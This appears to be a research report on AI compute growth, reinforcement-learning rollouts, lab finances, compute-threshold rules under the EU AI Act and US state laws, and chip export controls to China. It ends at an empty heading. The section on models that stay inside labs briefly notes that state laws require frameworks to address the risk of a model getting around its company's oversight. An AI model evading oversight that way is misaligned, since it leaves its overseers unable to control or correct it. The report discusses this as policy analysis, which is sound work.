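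Reinforcement learning makes long compute contracts somewhat safer. If a lab has fewer customers than it expected, it can use the spare chips to generate rollouts for training its next model. Those chips earn nothing meanwhile, so this helps a lab with plenty of cash more than one that needs the revenue to pay its bills. Some of Anthropic's long contracts require it to pay even for capacity it doesn't use.

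Anthropic also has a plan, called Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide the land, power and buildings, and Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Buildings take two or three years and chips take less, so Anthropic secures the data-centre space early and chooses the accelerators later, when it is more certain whether it needs racks for pretraining or memory-rich chips for rollouts.

The SpaceX leases could end as early as the spring of 2027. Of Anthropic's commitments, $213.8 billion can be terminated or depends on conditions such as a supplier finding finance or premises, and Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that before October 2027. Cape Fear Advisors therefore sees a risk that the SpaceX capacity will end before its replacement opens. The other long-term contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft reduce the risk, though they may not add enough capacity by mid-2027.

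### One giant site or several

Pretraining is the main reason to build a giant site, because rollouts and inference for customers can run anywhere. Nesov projects that in 2028 a lab will use about 3 GW of its 10 GW for its largest pretraining run, so the other 7 GW could be in smaller sites.

Anthropic's fleet is already spread across several sites. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held about 500,000 H100e at the end of 2025, roughly 40% of Anthropic's total. The rest was at other Amazon and Google sites, and Anthropic added SpaceX sites in 2026. OpenAI is relying more on very large campuses. In August it leased a 10 GW campus from SoftBank's SB Energy, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). This is probably the Ohio complex, with the extra 2 GW going to cooling and other equipment.

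The first 0.8 GW in Ohio would not be enough for the 2028 run that Nesov describes, which assumes 3 GW of Blackwell chips. By his figures, 0.8 GW of the newer Vera Rubin racks would do about two-thirds as much arithmetic. OpenAI could train for longer, link the site to others or settle for a smaller run. But adding rollout chips elsewhere wouldn't speed up the run, since pretraining has to come first.

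Neither lab has said publicly that it chose its sites because of RL. Power and speed of construction could also explain the choices, and Anthropic took Colossus 1 because the chips were already running.

### Which chips for rollouts, and when

Older chips can be good value for rollouts if they have enough memory for the model. Nesov expects the largest models of 2026 to have about 10 trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, the 5 terabytes of weights alone would fill the memory of eight H100 servers. A lab may still want to use those servers for rollouts from the smaller, cheaper models it also trains. But it needs the newest racks for rollouts from its flagship, and they are also the best for serving the flagship to customers.

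The labs' recent choices are consistent with this. Anthropic is reportedly giving up about 50,000 H200s at SpaceX, and OpenAI has signed a deal for AMD's MI455X, which has a large memory. But cost would explain both choices equally well.

To switch a chip from serving customers to generating rollouts, a lab has to stop sending it requests, load the weights of the model in training and connect the chip to the environments where agents practise. This is practical at Anthropic, which has spent years building software that assigns each job to the most suitable of its Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips across several clouds. Anthropic also schedules training around peak hours to cut costs, according to an unnamed source cited by Axios. Its example and the lab that Patel and AJ knew of in 2025 are the best public evidence that labs move chips between the two jobs.

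How much capacity this frees depends on how much customer demand differs between busy and quiet hours. Suppose a lab reserves 40% of its chips for customers, who use 60% of those chips on average. That leaves 16% of the fleet's total chip-hours idle. If rollouts took 30% of the fleet, using all the idle chip-hours would cover about half of them.

In practice a lab will recover less, because it needs some spare chips in case demand jumps, and because customers' agents increasingly work through the night. A six-hour rollout may also outlast the quiet period, and the lab would then have to pause it or move it to another chip, so short tasks suit borrowed chips better. The labs with the most uneven demand gain the most from switching, and these are probably the ones with many consumers in the same few time zones.

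### Models that only the lab uses

A lab's own staff also use its models. Anthropic lists internal use of Claude among the reasons for its compute commitments, along with research, model development and customer demand. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus, describes the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI do the research that produces better AI. Anthropic argues in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

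The labs may not be selling the strongest of these models. In November 2026, the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use.

Neither company has published how much compute it uses internally. Internal use adds demand that customer numbers don't reflect, and it has no natural peak hours, since research agents can work whenever chips are free. If a lab keeps its best model to itself, it has to pay to run that model with revenue from its older ones. That is easier to sustain while the older models are still ahead of what competitors sell.

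### How much room is left

OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than chip production because they started with a small share of the world's chips. At the end of 2025 they used about 2.9 million H100e of the 12–16 million that were running, or 18–24%. Epoch AI worked out how long this can continue if they hold 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples:

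share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

Their share would double to 40% in 2.4 years and reach 80% in 4.8 years, in late 2030. This result depends heavily on the growth rates, and world supply will probably grow by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.5 a year in 2027 and 2028.

| Growth per year, two labs | Growth per year, world | Years to 40% | Years to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.4 | 4.8 |
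| 4-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 4-fold | 2.3-fold | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 3-fold | 2.5-fold | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| 3-fold | 2.3-fold | 2.6 | 5.2 |

With slower world growth, the two labs would reach 80% during 2028, but they are unlikely to get that far. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and need much of it themselves. Thousands of companies that run smaller models need chips too. To get the last chips, the labs would have to outbid users who already earn money from them.

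The labs' planned power capacity provides a check on their shares of the world's compute. Suppose that at the end of 2027 OpenAI has 12 GW, which is Epoch AI's reading of "low double-digit", and Anthropic has 10 GW. If all 22 GW powered Blackwell chips, the two labs would have about 27 million H100 equivalents. If half powered Vera Rubin chips instead, they would have about 41 million. Roughly 91–106 million should be running worldwide by then, so the labs' combined share would be roughly 25% to 45%.

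So the two labs would still have room to increase their share at the start of 2028, but perhaps only enough to double it once more. When they stop gaining share, they can grow only as fast as total supply. A lab whose compute grows fourfold a year has ten times as much after 20 months, while at 2.3-fold a year the same increase takes 33 months.

### Nesov's case for a slowdown after 2028

Nesov reaches a similar date by looking at the cost of a single training system. The largest system cost $4–5 billion in 2024, compared with about $22–28 billion for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. If costs kept rising at that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He considers the 2028 system just about affordable and the 2030 system out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

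Nesov estimated that training compute would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. If spending then stopped rising and chips got 1.4 times cheaper each year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. Commenters pointed out that Nvidia's profit margin could shrink once growth slowed, making chips cheaper. Nesov replied that this would shorten the 22 years by about three. He also accepted that 2045 was plausible, since production would probably keep expanding. But another commenter argued that chips would improve more slowly if sales stopped growing, because chip companies would have less to spend on research.

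In 2026 Nesov projected how large the biggest models could become. He started from the power a lab could give to pretraining, assumed three months of training at 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, and checked that the next racks would have enough memory to serve a model that large.

| Year of model | Power for pretraining | Pretraining FLOP | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
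| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8 × 10²⁸ | 22 trillion | 650 trillion |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

The jump in total parameters projected for 2028 comes mostly from racks with more memory. Nvidia's planned Kyber racks, for the Vera Rubin Ultra chips, would each have about 110 terabytes. That would allow models to use only one in 30 of their weights for each token, instead of one in eight. If those racks are delayed, models would stay smaller, even at a lab with plenty of compute. The projections also assume that labs make up for scarce training data by repeating it and using more active parameters.

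The 2026 row fits the estimate of 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra fairly well, given how rough both are. The slowdown in the later rows is much milder than in his argument about costs. Pretraining compute grows 15-fold in the two years to 2028, or 3.9-fold a year, then 11-fold in the next three, or 2.2-fold a year. The slowdown is milder because he now assumes a leading lab's capacity will keep rising, from 10 GW at the end of 2027 to 40 GW at the end of 2030, which requires someone to pay for another 30 GW.

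OpenAI's own budget wouldn't cover that. The company expects to spend about $50 billion in 2026. If it ends the year with 5.5 GW, its capacity should average 3.7 GW, which works out to about $13.5 billion per gigawatt per year. At that rate, if OpenAI reaches 12 GW at the end of 2027, it will have spent about $170 billion over the two years. A budget of $750–856 billion would then leave $580–690 billion for 2028 to 2030, enough to run 14–17 GW on average. Its computing power could still grow as better chips replaced old ones, but much more slowly than in 2025. OpenAI raised the forecast twice in 2026 and could do so again.

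### Can revenue pay for more?

The case against a slowdown is that AI revenue has grown much faster than anyone planned. Anthropic's rose 12-fold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026), and its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 alone was $17 billion. Nesov suggested in 2025 that a company selling something mildly useful to everyone in the world might earn around $100 billion a year, and by that quarter Anthropic was already at an annual rate of $68 billion. A $770 billion training system no longer looks absurd if models can do a large part of people's jobs, because the market would then be some share of the world's wages, which run to tens of trillions of dollars.

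AI could also help by speeding up AI research. Better algorithms would make each chip more useful, but they wouldn't let the number of chips grow faster, at least not within two or three years.

If the labs stopped gaining share of the industry's compute but still wanted to quadruple their own every year, the industry's total would have to quadruple too. Even with chips providing 30% more compute per dollar each year, spending would have to roughly triple annually. Epoch AI expected total spending of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, around 1% of the world economy. Tripling for two more years would bring it to about 9% in 2029. Only an economy that AI was already transforming could support that growth, which would also require factories that nobody has started building.

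However, compute would keep growing even if spending slowed. In the forecast where spending rises 70% a year until 2028, chip companies will have sold about 253 million H100e by the end of that year. Even if spending then stayed flat, they would sell another 183 million in 2029, raising the total by 72%.

Anthropic's commitments show how much growth the labs are already counting on. It has to pay $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic's revenue for that year would be $193.6 billion if growth continued at the third quarter's pace, in which case the commitments would take 36% of it. In a scenario where growth slows, revenue would be $81.7 billion and the commitments would take 85%.

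From then until the end of 2030, the fixed payments average about $116 billion a year. To cover them while still spending about 50 cents on compute for each dollar it earns, Anthropic will need revenue of about $230 billion a year, more than three times the current rate. Its customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, and 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use.

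Anthropic can survive a bad year because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, about twice its commitments for the next year. In November it sold shares to the public at $83 each, more than expected (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic's record-breaking IPO priced at $83 per share, higher than expected*). Phillips (2026) writes in *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part* that shareholders will now watch whether the company can become a business that doesn't need constant new money from investors and suppliers. OpenAI is further from that point. In early 2026 it forecast that it would use up $25 billion of cash that year and $57 billion in 2027.

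The companies that build for the labs are more exposed. Many of them borrow, and Anthropic warns that its capacity could arrive late, cost more or not arrive at all if they lose access to credit. A $34.9 billion contract ends if the cloud company Lambda fails to secure the lease on its building. Lending to neoclouds had already tightened by November.

The Bank of England's warning that month also covers the larger borrowers. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the biggest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, equal to more than a third of the roughly $800 billion that the five largest were investing. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes it easier for trouble in one place to spread. Anthropic's arrangements are circular because Google and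 Amazon are its suppliers, investors and customers.

This evidence doesn't point to a halt in growth before 2028, because strong labs can still raise money and the largest cloud companies can pay for most of their investment from profits. But it makes it less likely that spending can keep tripling, since the labs have committed to far more than their present revenue can pay for, and part of the capacity depends on borrowers who are already struggling. OpenAI and Anthropic will probably nearly quadruple their compute in 2026 and triple it in 2027. In 2028, growth of 2- to 2.5-fold seems more likely, and it could be lower if revenue follows the slower of the two paths.

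## Do rules based on training compute still work?

Training-compute thresholds still identify the companies that build the most capable AI models. They are a weaker guide to what a particular model can do, because developers now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning (RL) and from letting it reason for longer. RL has also made it less clear what counts as training compute, since American state laws don't specify whether to include rollouts. That ambiguity affects few models, because the leading developers are far above every threshold. The bigger gap is in oversight of models that labs use internally but haven't released.

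### Why lawmakers chose compute

A government that wants to regulate only the most capable models needs a way to identify them, preferably before they are trained. Developers of large models have to plan their runs and reserve chips in advance, so they know roughly how much compute a model will need. The European Commission (2025) therefore tells them, in its guidelines to the EU's AI Act, to estimate a model's total training compute before the main pretraining run begins. A developer that expects to cross the Act's compute threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission.

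Training compute is also fairly easy to calculate. It combines the size of a model and the amount of training data into a single number, and the guidelines describe two common ways to estimate it:

- From the hardware: chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation
- From the model: about 6 × parameters × training tokens

The estimate can be up to 30% off, and every operation counts equally, whether the chip works in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic.

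The third reason was that compute tracked capability. For years, models improved fairly predictably as developers trained them with more compute, and dangerous abilities seemed most likely to appear first in the best models. As Ord explains in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a threshold let regulators focus on a handful of systems and leave the rest of the industry alone. But the Commission called training compute "an imperfect proxy" for capability when it chose a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, to help decide which models are general-purpose.

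RL makes the early estimate less reliable because a lab can extend an RL run that is going well, or start another one after the model is on sale. The guidelines treat all the developer's later work on a model as part of the same model's life, so a developer whose first estimate is below the threshold has to keep checking the total compute.

### What the laws count

Article 51(2) of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to things like public health or security. In August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million,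 whichever is higher.

The European Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't public, even data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Rollouts almost certainly count too, because the model generates them for its own training and the software often discards some. Ord also reads the Act as covering inference during training.

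The guidelines exclude compute for safety tests, failed experiments, and training the separate reward models that score rollouts. They don't list *running* a reward model or judge among the exclusions, so the general rule probably covers it.

The American threshold is ten times higher. *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer.

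The New York and Illinois laws use almost the same wording. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the revised text of the state's RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026.

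| | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| RL updates | Count | Count; the definition names RL |
| Rollouts | Almost certainly count | Probably count, but the definition doesn't mention them |
| Discarded rollouts | Almost certainly count | Unclear |
| Synthetic data for pretraining | Counts unless it is public | Not mentioned |

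"Computing for" reinforcement learning would ordinarily include rollouts, since RL can't happen without them. But the state definitions also refer to the computing power used to train the model, which someone could read as covering only weight updates.

### When the counting rule decides

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. During RL, the model generates another 50 trillion tokens, and the developer discards half of them and trains the model on the rest. This training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Generating all 50 trillion tokens takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, which adds 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

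| What the count includes | Total FLOP | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 6 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Pretraining and RL updates | 9 × 10²⁵ | No |
| The same, plus the rollouts used in updates | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | No, exactly on the line |
| The same, plus the discarded rollouts | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

The model is a frontier model under the state laws only if the discarded rollouts count toward its training compute. The rollouts don't affect its status in the EU, because pretraining alone puts it at six times the EU threshold.

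Few developers will be in this position for long. Counting all the rollouts raises the total by 22%, less than the 30% error the Commission accepts. If a developer's training compute grows 3.9-fold a year, as Nesov projects for the largest pretraining runs to 2028, it rises 22% in under two months. GPT-6 Astra, at an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would be far above the threshold under any reasonable rule.

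Including the FLOP used to generate rollouts will raise a model's total by more as RL takes a bigger share of training, but only up to a point. If the software discards half the rollouts, generating all of them takes two-thirds as many FLOP as the updates, so including them can raise the total by at most two-thirds.

Measuring rollout compute is a separate problem because the hardware formula requires a utilisation figure, which developers seldom publish for rollouts. Rollouts take a far larger share of the chip time than of the FLOP. A regulator could more simply ask how many tokens the model generated and multiply that by twice the number of active parameters.

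By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The state could use these reviews to add a sentence stating that rollouts count, including discarded ones, which would settle most of the ambiguity in its rule.

### Ord's two scenarios

Counting training compute more accurately can't help if capability depends less on training. Ord argues that if most new compute went into inference, the consequences would depend on whether labs used that inference to serve customers or to train models.

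In his deployment scenario, pretrained models stay at about the level of GPT-5, and further progress comes from letting them think for longer. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might then perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much inference compute, so training compute would be a poor guide to its abilities. Current methods often stop helping well before inference increases that much, but developers keep raising the limit. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute on a task as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

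This scenario has some advantages for safety. A lab's chips could run far fewer copies of a new model at once, so the model's arrival would be less abrupt. The first systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people, which would give researchers and officials time to study them. Stealing a model's weights would be less useful to someone who wanted to run it at scale, because the thief would still have to pay for the inference. However, someone who needed help with only a few dangerous tasks could afford to spend heavily on each.

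In the training scenario, labs use inference to make better models. They might generate high-quality synthetic text, in which case pretraining compute could start growing again and thresholds would work much as before. Or they might use what Ord calls iterated distillation and amplification, in which a lab runs a model for a long time on each problem, trains a new model to produce equally good answers quickly, and then repeats the process with the new model.

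DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used such a cycle to learn Go. A search program used the model's quick guesses about good moves to look many moves ahead, and training then taught the model to predict which moves the search would choose. Within 36 hours, it was better than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. By the end of training, it could play at a professional level without any search. Ord doesn't know whether language models can keep improving this way, since they might stop after a few rounds, and as of October 2025, he had seen no lab succeed.

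If they can, the strongest models could stay inside the labs while they improve. A cumulative threshold would count the compute, but Ord argues that the EU's rules require oversight only once a model is on the European market. Officials might not know how good the best models are or whether progress is speeding up.

The evidence from 2026 favours the training scenario, although both kinds of inference also grew. Training compute grew again with GPT-6 Astra, which used more than GPT-5, and Anthropic put most of its compute into research and development. Axios also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have far stronger models than their public ones, which fits this scenario.

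None of this proves that labs are running Ord's cycle. Labs also use research compute for experiments, and none has published how much of it they use for rollouts. The closest public example is Meta's Muse Spark, which learned to compress its long reasoning and then lengthened it again, but this happened within a single RL run.

Inference at deployment was growing too, though this reflected more users and tasks as well as longer reasoning. The limit on copies is also temporary. If costs keep falling at the rate Epoch AI found, a model that at first needed 100 times as much inference would no longer have that disadvantage in two to three years.

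### Are thresholds shortsighted?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises her as arguing that the relationship between training compute and risk changes and does not always run in the same direction, and that thresholds do not account for what happens when people use a model. OpenAI's models support her first point. GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, so a regulator who ranked models by training compute would have put them in the wrong order.

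Ansari goes further and says that training compute does not determine capability at the frontier. He also says that the EU threshold, like the US reporting rule that President Biden introduced and the Trump administration revoked, attaches no duties to inference. This is true of inference at deployment, but the Commission's guidelines do count inference during training, in some detail. The EU also considers deployment once a model crosses the threshold. Ord notes that its code of practice for advanced models requires developers to consider inference compute when they assess risk.

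The usual reply is that a threshold only selects the models that deserve a closer look, and tests and monitoring then establish how dangerous they are. Ansari accepts this, calling thresholds a useful "pre-screen" that can't be the whole of a governance regime. Ord agrees that regulators shouldn't abandon them, because the most capable models will probably still use a lot of training compute, and those models also benefit from longer reasoning.

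A compute threshold can work as a filter without ranking models correctly, as long as it misses few dangerous models and doesn't burden too many harmless ones. The laws differ in how they handle dangerous models that fall below the threshold. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The three state definitions have no equivalent provision. In SB 53, California's lawmakers acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models that are behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that this might require another law.

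Only a handful of models were above the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in July 2026, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. France and Germany wanted to raise the EU's lower threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it and giving developers a way to contest the presumption of systemic risk.

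An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that in April the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although observers expected tens of models to cross it within months.

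Whether to raise the compute threshold depends on its purpose. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, so the threshold has to rise as the frontier advances or it will cover ordinary models. If the aim is instead to catch any model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute each year. One threshold can't serve both purposes for long, which is a good reason to use it only to identify frontier models and to look for specific dangers by other means.

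### Alternatives

SB 53 gives California's Department of Technology some sensible criteria for judging a definition. Developers should be able to tell early whether it covers them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to check the answer. The main alternatives do well on some of these and badly on others:

| Test | Can a developer know before training? | Can outsiders check? | Does it track capability? |
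|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative training compute | Roughly | Only with the developer's records | Loosely |
| Company revenue | Yes, from last year's accounts | Yes, if the accounts are public | Weakly |
| Spending on AI research | Roughly | Partly, from accounts | Loosely |
| Capability tests | No | Yes, with access to the model | Directly, for the abilities tested |

A fuller cumulative count would fix the problem with rollouts but would still miss inference at deployment. Ord considers a second, lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, for models post-trained to use a lot of inference. He warns that this would blur the clear line that makes thresholds convenient. It would also cover many small developers, since almost every new language model now gets some training in reasoning.

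The state laws already use revenue, but only in addition to the compute test. Any developer of a frontier model must publish basic facts about it and report serious safety incidents. The heavier duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework, apply only to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Illinois will also require those companies to hire independent auditors every year from 2028, which neither California nor New York does.

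Revenue is easy to check but can lag well behind capability. Anthropic's 12-fold growth in 2025 means its revenue was only about $380 million in 2024. If these laws had been in force in 2025, Anthropic would have escaped the heavier duties despite being one of the world's leading labs. A revenue test is least dependable in Ord's training scenario, because a lab that kept its best models to itself would earn nothing directly from them.

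Research spending would be a better sign of what a lab is trying to build. It includes rollouts, synthetic data and failed experiments, so nobody has to decide which of them count as training. It also covers far more than the final training runs, which accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, relied partly on a spending threshold of $100 million in training compute. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes how lawmakers then replaced much of the text with California's in a deal with the governor. A spending test would need careful accounting rules because companies report research costs in different ways. Changes in chip prices would also alter how much computing a given sum buys.

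The US federal government has chosen capability tests. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order creates no licensing requirement.

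This approach measures a danger directly, and it could catch a model that reached the same ability with little training compute. But it covers only cyber abilities, and testing can't begin until a developer has a model to submit. The result also depends on how much inference the testers allow. A model that can't complete a task in ten minutes might complete it in a week, so Ord wants tests to assume large inference budgets.

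Compute and capability tests work best in sequence. SB 53 already partly combines them. Its compute threshold determines which developers are covered, and the large ones must then set capability thresholds for catastrophic risk. The weakness is that each company chooses its own capability thresholds, although Illinois's auditors will at least check whether the company followed its framework.

Rules could also apply when a model runs. Ansari lists 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and finds that commercial technology exists for 15 of them. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement, though a second rater agreed on five of the seven that he checked. More importantly, Ansari's ratings are for a company that cooperates. He rates none of the 20 as adequate against a capable state that is running the model itself. Monitoring individual queries, unlike counting training compute,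 would also intrude on users' privacy.

### Models that stay inside the lab

The rules on internal use apply most directly to the training scenario. All three state laws define a frontier model by its training compute, whether or not anyone outside the company can use it. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also review its safety assessments before using a model extensively in-house.

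Every three months, the developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. California lets the developer set a different reasonable schedule, while New York and Illinois require the state to agree to the change. The summaries are exempt from public-records laws, so officials may learn about an unreleased model long before the public does.

The position in the EU is less settled. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market, which supports Ord's reading. Ansari cites a legal analysis that finds the Act does apply to AI systems companies use internally, with narrow exceptions, but says nobody has worked out what the duties mean in practice.

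Even the state reports may not give officials what they most need, because a summary of risks doesn't have to include how capable the model is, how much compute the company is using to improve it, or how quickly it is getting better. Ord recommends that companies disclose the current capabilities of their systems, including those they don't intend to sell, and their near-term plans for improving them.

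The state duties could also be short-lived. In June 2026 a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives circulated a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress overrode the state laws without writing its own rules on internal use, the United States would lose its main legal requirement for labs to report on models that the public can't see.

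## What does the shift mean for chip export controls and for tracking large training runs?

Export controls based on a chip's arithmetic speed restrict pretraining more than reinforcement learning (RL), because generating rollouts depends mainly on memory. US rules now take memory into account, and since November 2026 they also cover many of the advanced chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chinese chips compare better with Nvidia's in memory than in arithmetic speed, but China makes so few of them that its total capacity is far behind in both. RL also makes large training runs harder to track, since rollouts can run at many sites and look much like serving customers.

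### What the controls measure

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence. Its 2022 rules for China restricted chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia then designed the H800, an H100 with slower links, which Chinese companies could buy until BIS tightened the rules in October 2023.

Since then, the main measure has been total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation:

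- H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
- H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368

A company needs a licence to send China any data-centre chip with a total processing performance score of 4,800 or more, and some weaker chips that do a lot of arithmetic for their size. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below these limits. It has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory is larger and about 19% faster.

The H20's memory mattered less when export controls aimed to limit pretraining. As labs began spending more of their training time on rollouts, the H20 became a better training chip than its TPP suggested. RollArt tested the chip and found it good value for long chains of reasoning.

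In early 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had about 1.3 million H20s on order. Those chips equal about 195,000 H100s in arithmetic throughput and about 1.55 million in memory bandwidth.

### The case for restricting the H20

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, argued that the government should stop that $16 billion order. Labs were using inference to make synthetic data, run RL and get better answers from finished models, and IFP said the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 at inference. The order would have more than doubled China's stock of H20s. It would also have used manufacturing capacity that Nvidia needed for American customers, because the company lacked the supplies to meet demand.

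IFP thought the order was probably already illegal under a separate rule that bars chips from Chinese supercomputers above a certain size. 1.3 million H20s would have filled about 500 data centres of the largest size allowed. For the longer term, IFP proposed that BIS control inference chips either by restricting any data-centre chip packaged with HBM that already needs a licence when sold separately, or by adding memory bandwidth to the criteria it uses to restrict chips. The bandwidth criterion would be easier to adjust as chips improve.

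Somala argues in *Ban the H20* that every year of delay in restricting the H20 would let China build up a lasting stock of chips for inference. Chips' arithmetic speed had been growing about threefold every two years, but their memory bandwidth only 1.6-fold, so old chips stay useful for inference long after they are too slow for pretraining. Somala estimated that a chip one generation old could deliver 60–70% of the newest one's inference performance.

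He also thought China's data centres were better suited to inference. Many Chinese companies bought GPUs in 2023 for models they later abandoned. The chips ended up in small, scattered clusters that are poor for pretraining but can still generate text.

Some of Somala's figures look weaker now. Memory bandwidth rises from 8 terabytes per second on Nvidia's Blackwell to 22 on Rubin, so a Blackwell chip has only 36% of Rubin's bandwidth, and an H20 has 18%. DeepSeek has also published many of the efficient methods that he suggested could outweigh a 15-fold disadvantage in hardware, so American labs can use them too. His main point has held up better, since most of the large RL runs with published figures use more chips for generating outputs than for updating the model.

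### The case for selling it

In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, Leicht sets out the best argument he can find for selling H20s to China, without fully endorsing it. In his account, US controls since 2022 aimed to keep China from building frontier AI, not to hold back its economy. The H20 could run and improve existing models, but nobody could build a competitive frontier model with H20s alone. China planned to use AI throughout its economy. A ban on inference chips would therefore look like an attempt to limit China's growth, and Chinese officials would wonder what the United States might restrict next.

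Leicht worries that China could respond by sabotaging American AI projects, starting a state-run project of its own, restricting exports of rare materials, or even speeding up its plans for Taiwan. If the US government believes it is winning the AI race, it has little reason to risk provoking this. Selling H20s might also slow China's chip industry, because companies that run their models on Nvidia chips have less reason to adapt their software to Huawei's.

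Critics of the sales reply that imported H20s free up China's more powerful chips for training. Leicht accepts the logic but says a limit on China's total compute is hard to separate from a limit on its economy.

His own main doubt is that each H20 China imports could free a Huawei chip for export to compete with American products. More recent evidence supports this concern. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei is keeping its chips in China because it can't make enough for Chinese customers, a shortage that more imports from Nvidia would ease.

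The growth of RL undermines Leicht's distinction between chips for building models and chips for running them. He acknowledges that the distinction has become less clear, but if RL keeps pace with pretraining, it could take about three-quarters of a final run's chip time, mostly for rollouts. A chip that is good at running models would then also be good for much of the work of building them. This doesn't affect his argument about China's reaction, which depends on how Chinese officials would interpret a ban.

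### From the H20 to the H200

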